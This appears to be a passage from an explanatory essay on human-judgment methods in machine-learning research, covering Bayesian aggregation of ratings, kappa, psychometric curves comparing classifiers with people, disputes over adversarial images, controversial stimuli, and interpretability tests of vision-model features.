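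The saving depends heavily on whether SigLIP can recognize the concept, so guided sampling is of little use for unusual concepts that SigLIP misses. In a test with 180 images per neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP separated images with the concept from images without it. For about half the neurons, SigLIP did this almost perfectly, and guided sampling reduced the average relative error of the estimated correlation to 9%, from 68% under random sampling. Where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

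### Weighing votes instead of counting them

A majority vote treats a two-to-one vote in favour as a definite yes, while averaging records it as 0.67. Neither rule accounts for how rare the concept is or how often judges err. Oikarinen and colleagues compare both rules with a third, which uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the concept is present given the ratings.

The calculation is easiest in odds. It starts with the odds before anyone votes, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, for every yes. For every no, it divides by the same number. A yes and a no therefore cancel out, and a five-to-four vote is worth exactly as much as one judge's yes. With three judges and a prior probability of 5%, the rules give these values:

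| Votes for "present" | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 15% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The prior probability that an image contains the concept can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can supply a different one for each. A two-to-one vote raises a prior of 60% to 83%, but raises a prior of 0.5% to only 1.7%.

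Oikarinen and colleagues report that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three, and that combining it with importance sampling makes a study about 40 times cheaper. Importance sampling contributes more to this saving than aggregation does. In a simulation with a 23% error rate, Bayesian aggregation alone needed 25 times as many evaluations as the two techniques together.

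Most of the benefit of the Bayesian rule seems to come from SigLIP's priors rather than from the arithmetic. Oikarinen and colleagues planned to use three judges and 180 images per neuron in the main study, and at that size they expected a relative error of about 25% with a uniform prior and 20% with SigLIP's. In the main study, the scores with a uniform prior were close to those from a plain majority vote. With SigLIP's priors, the results combine human and machine judgement, so they only partly reflect what people saw.

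The Bayesian rule also uses one error rate for all images, although the data suggest that some images are much harder than others. Oikarinen and colleagues tried replacing the single rate with the beta distribution here too, but it did slightly worse. They are unsure why, but suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate how hard an image is.

### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five automated methods each proposed an explanation for every neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. The study cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. The table gives the average correlation for each method.

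| Method | ResNet-50, majority vote | ResNet-50, SigLIP priors | ViT-B-16, majority vote | ViT-B-16, SigLIP priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to fit the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use large language models to write their descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. They concentrate on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and the quality of their descriptions varies more from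 neuron to neuron. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which judges cannot check against a photograph.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the order of the methods. The version in the study uses one SigLIP model to find its concepts, and another SigLIP model supplies the priors for scoring them. If both models misrecognize the same images, the priors will raise the method's score for those mistakes. With a uniform prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16), though the leads over the other three methods are. Oikarinen and colleagues got similar results with priors from SigLIP 2, but a newer model of the same family may well make the same mistakes.

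Another test gives the ranking some independent support. Oikarinen and colleagues used the explanations to pick ResNet-50 neurons that might recognize classes from other datasets, then checked the neurons against those datasets' labels. The neurons picked using Linear Explanations performed best on all three datasets, although the margin over CLIP-Dissect was negligible on one (0.727 against 0.726, where 0.5 is chance).

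All the correlations are low. Judges' errors explain part of this, since even the perfect neuron scored only 0.21, but probably not all of it. When SigLIP alone labelled the images, which removed human error, Linear Explanations still reached only 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things that one short phrase cannot cover. Some have a simple explanation, such as one in ViT-B-16 that seems to activate only for ibex and mountain goats.

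The results may not carry over to other features. Oikarinen and colleagues think methods like DnD and MAIA could do better on a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to respond to a single thing, so their strongest examples are more representative. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that judges without specialist knowledge may favour simple explanations over more complex ones. The judges would share this bias, so adding more judges would not correct it.

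### What agreement coefficients measure

Researchers often report agreement as evidence that their judges did a good job. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who each select 5% of images at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both left an image unselected.

Agreement coefficients allow for this. The most familiar family, called kappa, applies the correction for guessing to agreement instead of accuracy:

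kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Oikarinen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.395 for the Mechanical Turk judges in the validation study. In the main study, kappa for the Mechanical Turk judges was 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. When three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the ten validation neurons, their kappa was 0.774.

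Kappa depends on both the judges and how common the concept is. Judges who err independently 23% of the time would have a kappa of 0.29 if half the images contained the concept, but about 0.02 if only 1% did. The lower values in the main study therefore don't prove that its judges were more careless. The study's explanations were often poor, which can leave judges with few clear examples to agree on.

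By the same calculation, a 23% error rate allows a kappa of at most 0.29 if errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. The judges in the validation study reached 0.395. This could happen if they missed a concept much more often than they saw one that wasn't there, but more likely certain images misled several judges at once. Some of their agreement would then be shared mistakes, which count toward kappa in the same way as shared correct answers.

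### When disagreement is the result

Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement in their study came from ambiguity in the task, and they suggest that letting judges mark an answer as indeterminate could improve the validation.

Ambiguity is more common in text. Suppose a chatbot replies to a request with "That may not be a good idea", and 50 of 90 judges call this a refusal while 40 call it advice. The majority response is "refusal", and a company that relied on it would underestimate how many users would keep asking. If the aim is to learn the reply's reader meaning, the finding is the 50–40 split, because the majority response leaves out the 40 judges who called the reply advice.

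Bayesian aggregation makes matters worse here because it treats one answer as true and every other answer as an error. If judges err 23% of the time and the prior probability of a refusal is 5%, a vote of 50 to 40 for "refusal" gives a probability above 99.9% that the reply is a refusal. That figure would be correct if the reply had one correct reading that judges sometimes missed, but it is meaningless for a sentence that people read in two ways.

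To tell ambiguity from carelessness, the researcher needs to measure the judges' error rate on stimuli with clear answers and use enough judges per stimulus. With nine judges who err 23% of the time, about 12% of clear stimuli will split five to four, so one such split is weak evidence of ambiguity. With 90 judges, a split as close as 50 to 40 would almost never arise from independent errors at that rate. The researcher can also put the same question to the same judges a week later. Careless judges will often change their answers, whereas judges who interpret the stimulus differently should mostly repeat theirs.

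## What a classifier's label means, tested against human labels

An image classifier works much like a human judge in a forced-choice experiment, picking the word on a list that best fits a picture. A researcher can therefore show people and a classifier the same images and compare the ones people call "rabbit" with the ones the classifier labels "rabbit". The more these two sets differ, the less a reader can rely on the label's everyday meaning.

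Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 images "rabbit", the classifier labels 120 "rabbit", and 90 images get the label from both. The 30 images that only the classifier labels "rabbit" are the most important to examine. If most of them show empty lawns, the classifier's label probably depends on grass as well as on rabbits.

Ordinary photographs rarely reveal such differences, because developers train classifiers to reproduce human labels on photographs of that kind. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to detect the camera and still score well on ordinary photographs. To check whether it had, a researcher would need pictures taken with the camera more typical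 of the other category, such as a wolf photographed with a phone.

### Psychometric curves

One way to get such pictures is to change an image by degrees, from a clear duck to a clear rabbit, and record where the answers change. The psychometric curve plots the share of "rabbit" answers against the amount of rabbit in the image, here called α, which runs from 0 to 1. A common formula for it is:

share of "rabbit" answers = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(α − *b*)))

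The boundary *b* is the value of α at which half the answers are "rabbit", and *s* determines how steeply the curve rises there. The table shows three invented curves.

| Amount of rabbit (α) | People (*b* = 0.5, *s* = 24) | Classifier with a shifted curve (*b* = 0.4, *s* = 24) | Classifier with a flatter curve (*b* = 0.5, *s* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 50% | 31% |
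| 0.5 | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 100% | 83% |

With the shifted curve, the classifier labels more images "rabbit" than people do, including many that nearly everyone would call ducks. With the flatter curve, the boundary is in the same place, but the label depends less on what the image shows.

A flat curve for a group of people is harder to interpret. Each person may be unsure about the images in the middle, or each may be sure but draw the line in a different place. If half the judges switch to "rabbit" at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, the group will give 50% "rabbit" answers to everything in between, even though no judge is unsure. To separate the two cases, researchers can fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the boundaries and slopes.

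### Ducks, elephants and rabbits

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, did this with a modern version of the duck–rabbit, an 1890s drawing that people can see as either animal. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that converts a text prompt into a list of numbers and generates a picture from them. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" with those for "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and tried each mixture at six guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt steers the picture. They generated ten pictures for each combination, or 300 in total. Another 300 mixed an elephant with a rabbit.

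Twenty people judged each set. The researchers discarded one duck–rabbit participant's data because the response pattern was unrealistic, which left 39 people in all. Each duck–rabbit participant completed 300 trials, seeing an image for half a second in each and then choosing "duck" or "rabbit".

Eight classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet processed the same images. Those categories include neither "duck" nor "rabbit", so Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities for two duck categories (drake and red-breasted merganser) and, separately, for three rabbit categories (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They used the result as the probability that a simulated participant would answer "rabbit" rather than "duck", and drew random answers from it so that they could fit the same curves to people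 and classifiers.

The boundaries varied with the guidance scale and, among the classifiers, from one network to another:

| Condition | People's average boundary | Boundaries of the eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Duck–rabbit | 0.469 to 0.494 | 0.362 to 0.464 |
| Elephant–rabbit | 0.481 to 0.526 | 0.439 to 0.531 |

In the duck–rabbit condition, every classifier needed less rabbit than people did before "rabbit" became the more likely answer, at all six guidance scales. At the lowest scale, for example, ResNet-50's boundary was 0.400, compared with 0.494 for people.

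The elephant–rabbit result is less clear. Hu and colleagues measure bias as the boundary's distance from the midpoint of 0.5, and conclude that people were again less biased than the classifiers. But at the lowest guidance scale, people's boundary was 0.026 from the midpoint, further than the boundaries of seven of the eight classifiers. AlexNet, the oldest network in the study, leaned towards "elephant" at every scale, while the others mostly leaned towards "rabbit".

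A boundary at 0.5 is not necessarily more correct than one at 0.4, because an equal mixture of two lists of numbers may not produce a picture that looks equally like both animals. The gap between people and classifiers does not depend on the midpoint being correct, since both judged the same pictures.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the classifiers could tell generated ducks from generated rabbits, since failing at this could explain the gap. Seven classifiers correctly labelled all 120 pictures made from the pure prompts, and AlexNet labelled 119 correctly. The labels therefore match the human words on clear cases and differ from them only when a picture combines the two animals.

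The cause of the difference is unclear. Eight networks with different designs had broadly similar boundaries, and those of CORnet-S, whose design imitates biological vision, were not much closer to people's than the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect that training matters more than design, but they say the generated pictures may instead be responsible.

The method of combining categories may also contribute. Suppose a classifier gives each of the three rabbit categories a probability of 3% and each of the two duck categories 1%. The calculation turns this into 75% "rabbit", even though the classifier put 89% of its probability on other categories, such as geese or cats. The human participants could not reject both words either, so some of their answers may be for images that did not look much like either animal to them.

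The classifiers' curves were generally steeper than people's. This may mostly reflect fatigue and the half-second limit per picture, rather than how people use the words. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because many of the reported slopes fall outside their own confidence intervals.

### When people can no longer tell

A label can also cover images in which people recognize nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) tested this with small photographs from ten categories. Borji altered them more and more heavily but kept only images that the classifier still labeled correctly. The classifier's 100% accuracy is therefore a result of this selection, and the experiment measures how heavily the photographs can be altered before people stop recognizing them.

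Participants chose one of the ten categories or pressed a button marked "cannot tell". Nobody saw the same photograph at two levels of change, and unaltered photographs were mixed in to check that participants were paying attention. The table gives the number of each kind of answer, calculated from the published percentages. The size of the change is the distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. At 16, the change is about as large as the content of the image itself.

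| Size of change | Correct | Wrong category | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Borji added the button so that lucky guesses would not count as recognition. The button has only a modest effect on the scores. At level 8, replacing the seven "cannot tell" answers with random guesses among the ten categories would have raised the expected accuracy from 37% to about 41%.

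More usefully, the "cannot tell" option separates two kinds of failure. At level 5, five of the seven failures were wrong categories, so people still thought they saw something. At level 16, ten of the eleven failures were "cannot tell". Most people no longer saw an object, while the classifier assigned the original label with nearly 100% confidence. An ordinary forced choice would have recorded wrong categories at both levels, and a researcher might have concluded that the altered images looked like other animals or vehicles.

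The figures come from a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements, with only 12 in the last row. This is enough data to show the large drop in recognition, but not to establish smaller differences. Borji also showed people photographs with an equal amount of random noise, to test whether the particular pattern of change mattered. At level 5, people recognized 50% of the noisy photographs and 63% of the specially altered ones, but the pilot was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

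### The dispute over adversarial images

The idea that people and classifiers recognize different things in the same image had already led to a dispute over adversarial images, which are altered or synthesized to make a classifier mislabel them. For example, a classifier might label a pattern of coloured lines "baseball". Researchers had described some of these images as completely unrecognizable to people, but few had asked people about them.

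Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with about 1,800 people. They told most participants that a machine had labelled the images, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its answers. In the first experiment, participants chose between AlexNet's label for each of 48 synthesized images and a label picked at random from the other images' labels. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

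A random alternative is easy to reject. Someone may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because of its colour. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the alternative, which was "pretzel" for this image. In a third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. One version asked them to guess the machine's answer, and another asked "What is this?", which is closer to asking what the label means to them. Both versions gave nearly the same result.

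Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people's answers matched the classifier's. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Experiment | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the classifier | Chance level |
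|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant needed only two matches to count as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that this method would make about 45% of blindfolded participants appear to agree with the classifier. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the classifier on half the images. For at least three-quarters of the images, the most common human answer differed from the classifier's label.

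Zhou and Firestone's figures still show that the classifier's labels are not arbitrary. In the version where people guessed the machine's answer, its label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues attribute this to two groups of images. A few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", simply show the labelled object. Others share a colour or shape with it, which lets people rule out most of the alternatives.

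They tested this explanation by changing the answer options. For one image, a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also suit an orange curve. Across ten images with alternatives like these, people chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the chance level of 25%. Another group saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives and chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time.

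The researchers chose these alternatives because they seemed to fit the images, which was bound to reduce agreement. But the classifier could assign any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, including "lighter" and "table lamp", and still gave one label a probability above 99%. Several labels seemed equally good to people looking at the features that led the classifier to just one.

The choice of images mattered just as much. Dujmović and colleagues first asked 100 people which of five adversarial images for each label looked most and least like the object. New participants agreed with the classifier well above chance on the images picked as most like the object and below chance on those picked as least like it, although the classifier was equally confident about both. With static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance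 for any single image. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like images, agreement was above chance for all eight.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose among competing labels, they agreed with the networks less often than chance would predict, so they preferred other labels. They also agreed more with one another than with the networks. The images therefore had some shared meaning for people, but that meaning differed from the networks' label.

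Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They doubted that people would identify most of the images without labels, and they distinguished looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier cannot express this difference because it must choose a label from a fixed list, so "bagel" may mean only that the image is more like a bagel than like anything else on the list.

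However, a classifier can divide its probability among many labels when none fits well, and it did not do so for these images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that its confidence in one label may be misleading, because the last step of the calculation exaggerates small differences between the labels' scores. The same step, applied to people's votes, could turn a narrow plurality into near-certainty. It would make people confident of the classifier's label for most of the static-like images, where that label was also the most common human answer, but of a different label for most of the images in the 48-label experiments.

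### Choosing images on which models disagree

Both sides in this dispute could change the results by choosing different images. Golan and colleagues propose using images that two models label differently, which they call controversial stimuli. If one model labels an image a 7 and the other labels it a 3, a person's answer cannot agree with both, so every clear answer counts against at least one model. The researcher does not need to know the correct answer in advance.

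Ordinary images are much less efficient for comparing models. Two models that are each right on 99% of test images can disagree on at most 2% of them, so at least 980 of 1,000 human judgements would not help determine which model is closer to people.

Golan and colleagues score each image by how strongly the models disagree. If *A*(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7, the score for an image that A should read as a 7 and B as a 3 is the smallest of four numbers:

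score = min{ *A*(7), 1 − *A*(3), *B*(3), 1 − *B*(7) }

For example, model A might assign 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while model B assigns 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. The score is the lowest of these, 0.80, so the image passes the researchers' threshold of 0.75. If B also assigned 0.95 to a 7, the last number would be 0.05 and the image would be useless for comparing the two models.

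The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people judged 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so people could report several digits in one image or none. The researchers modified the models so that they could do the same, which removes the objection that a classifier has to pick a digit.

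A second experiment, with 60 people, compared seven models on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In both experiments, Golan and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings. As a benchmark, they correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of the others. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as that average did.

People disagreed with both models on many controversial images. Pairs of networks that had learned only to label images often detected different digits in patterns where people saw none. The models whose judgements were closest to people's had also learned what images of each category, or images in general, tend to look like. The best of these was Analysis by Synthesis for digits and the Joint Energy Model for photographs.

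The models ranked differently on the ordinary images alone. Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings of digits less well than the networks that had only learned to assign labels. For photographs, the best model was a network of that kind, which had ranked fourth of seven overall. A model can thus be the closest to human usage on familiar images but far from it on strange ones, and Golan and colleagues want researchers to keep testing both kinds.

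Golan and colleagues' method also takes a lot of work when there are many labels. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of labels for each pair of models, and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet would give 999,000. They suggest testing only a sample of the pairs.

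## What an internal feature responds to

Unlike a classifier's label, a feature inside a network doesn't come with a word that people already use, so a researcher has to work out what its activations track. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate the feature most and name what they share. But people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures, so finding one is little evidence that the feature responds to it. Several experiments therefore test judges' interpretations by having them apply those interpretations to new cases, where their answers can be wrong.

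### The word that does not belong

An early test of this kind came from research on topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and the model represents each document as a mixture of topics. The model learns topics without labelled examples, so there is no correct list to compare them with. Before then, most researchers had only printed some topics or asserted that they made sense.

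Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the word intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves*. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Judges saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. The topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder, and researchers read a high score as a sign that the topic is coherent. Judges never have to name the theme, so nobody has to decide whether "animals" and "livestock" count as the same answer.

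Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each list. One topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges agreed that "taxis" was the intruder. But the model had put "taxis" in the topic, so at most one judge can have found the real intruder. The topic therefore scored no more than 12.5%, which is below chance.

A low score can also occur because the intruder is too closely related to the other words. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model usually predicted the words of unseen documents best, yet judges did worst on its topics. This model learns which topics tend to occur together, and they suspect that some of its intruders came from closely related topics. For example, if the list is about elections and the intruder is "senate",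 judges may miss it even though the other five words belong together.

Five words are also a tiny part of a topic that covers a vocabulary of more than 8,000. A second task, topic intrusion, therefore tested whether topics fit the documents that the model assigns them to. Judges read the title and first few sentences of an article, then saw four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the model's most prominent topics for the article, and the judges had to find the fourth. Their choices matched the model's topic assignments well for a Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

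### Choosing between two photographs

For features of image models, photographs take the place of words. The largest experiment of this kind is by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. One trial works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a feature and rank photographs from ImageNet by how strongly they activate it.
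2. On the right of the screen, the judge sees nine reference images that activate the feature strongly. On the left are nine that activate it weakly.
3. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom.
4. The judge picks the query image that goes with the strongly activating references and states a level of confidence from 1 to 3.
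5. The screen shows whether the choice was correct.

Judges do not need to know what a neural network is, and someone who guesses will be right half the time. Another version of the task used synthesized images as references, which helped judges less than photographs did.

The study covered nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. It included vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into square patches and processes them together. The researchers drew 84 features at random from each model, and 30 people judged each feature.

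With photographs as references, judges were right about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference either. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to how well judges did with photographs. Better performance did not make the components of topic models easier to understand either.

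The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, which uses query images from the extremes of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two models with less extreme queries and the same kind of references. Accuracy fell steeply, even when the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of activation. Features that judges found easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy.

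Moderate activations could have a different cause from strong ones, and the references would then not help judges with the harder queries. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But a smooth distribution can still combine two causes. The neuron that activates for both trains and invertebrates, for example, need not have a gap between its activations for the two. Either way, judges who score 80% have learned to recognize a feature's strongest images and may know little about the rest of its behaviour.

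### Right answers by elimination

Judges can also choose the right photograph without knowing what the feature responds to. If several of the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the queries, a judge can pick the other query knowing only that the feature doesn't respond strongly to corn.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. They took two models from the earlier study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the feature. If judges needed to know what the feature responds to, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

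For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both results are above chance, and the intervals do not overlap, so elimination helps more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

Knowing what a feature does not respond to is still knowledge about the feature, and a measure of prediction can reasonably count a correct answer however the judge arrived at it. But this knowledge does not help a researcher name the feature, because "not corn" is equally true of features for dogs, wheels and snow.

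### Whether the ranking reverses

Colin and colleagues also claim that the order of the two models reverses once they account for elimination. They give original scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, then subtract each model's baseline, its score with the uninformative references. The last row of the table instead applies the correction for guessing, with the measured baseline in place of the chance level.

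| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy − baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| (Accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) | 57.5% | 56.9% |

After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points. Colin and colleagues give the margin as 27 points, probably because they used unrounded scores. Correcting for guessing makes the two models almost equal.

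The second method is better justified. Suppose judges understand the feature in a share *k* of the trials and rely on elimination in the rest, where they succeed at the baseline rate *b*. The correction then recovers *k*, whereas subtraction gives *k*(1 − *b*), which also depends on the baseline. A perfect score would be 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 46.4 points above it for ViT-B/32. If judges understood exactly 57% of the trials for both models, subtraction would give 22.8 and 26.4 points, and ViT-B/32 would seem to be ahead.

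The correction assumes that confused judges in the original experiment eliminated as successfully as judges in the control. This may not hold, because people with no other information may study the weakly activating images more closely. Even if it does, sampling error makes the order of the models uncertain. Across the confidence intervals for the baselines, the corrected score ranges from about 55% to 59% for both models. The original gap of three points was also well below the ten points that Zimmermann and colleagues had set as the smallest difference that matters in practice.

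The control matters more when comparing all nine models. If two models both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 50% and the other a baseline of 60%, their corrected scores are 60% and 50%. Models with nearly equal raw scores could therefore differ by about ten points after correction, but Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two of the models.

### Clicking where the feature is

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons.

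To choose comparable features, they took 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, and ran all the models on them. For each photograph, they picked the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a simple classifier they had trained on top of the model. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, with one to three trials per feature on average. A pilot had shown that testing more features gives a steadier average for the model than testing a few features repeatedly.

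In both tasks, the judge first studies the feature through a synthesized image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps mark the regions that matter for the activation. Colin and colleagues made them with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

The first task measures localizability, which is how well people can predict where a feature will be active in a new photograph. The judge clicks on a location, and the score depends on the heat at that point, according to a heatmap that the judge does not see. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let *m* be the corresponding share for a pixel of average heat. The rule is:

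score = *p* / (2*m*) if *p* is below *m*

score = 0.5 + (*p* − *m*) / (2(1 − *m*)) otherwise

Suppose a pixel of average heat is hotter than 70% of the image, so *m* is 0.7. A click on a pixel hotter than 91% of the image scores 0.85, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25. The hottest pixel always scores 1 and a pixel of average heat 0.5.

Random clicks do not generally average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, the expected score is 0.75 − *m*/2, which is 0.40 in this example. It equals 0.5 only when a pixel of average heat is also the median pixel. When a feature is active in one small spot, a few very hot pixels pull the average above the median, and random clicks score below 0.5. The chance level therefore still varies between features, but this puts compact features at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain why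 they do well.

But people do not click at random. A judge who ignores the references and clicks on the main object may often be right, because features that help to classify a photograph are probably often active on the object it shows. The instructions warned judges that the feature was not necessarily about the main object. Colin and colleagues argue that judges must rely on real understanding because there is no wrong option to eliminate, but they report no version of the clicking task with uninformative references. That control, which exposed a flaw in the older task, would show how much of the new score comes from habits like clicking on the main object.

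### Describing the feature

The second task measures how accurately people can say what a feature represents, which Colin and colleagues call semanticity. Judges write a one-sentence description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Two automatic scores replace a human coder.

The first score, plausibility, measures how well a description fits the photographs. Colin and colleagues cut a small square around the hottest point in each of the nine strongly activating photographs, then used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare the squares with the description. Scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from other features score 0.19 on average. The second score, agreement, uses a language model to measure how similar judges' descriptions of the same feature are.

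The confidence ratings help interpret a poor result. If judges disagree and feel unsure, the feature is probably ambiguous. If they feel sure but their descriptions do not fit the feature, they have more likely misunderstood it.

### Supervised models and foundation models

The study compared six vision transformers. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images with human labels, which is called supervised training. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

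Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives each model's typical score, with localizability on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
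| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S did better than every foundation model on all three measures of interpretability, although ViT-S beat CLIP by only 0.6 points on the clicking task. The measures ranked the models similarly, with pairwise correlations of 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures reflect a stable property of the models and not a quirk of one task. However, judges study the same images and heatmaps in both tasks, and the heatmaps also determine which squares CLIP compares with the descriptions.

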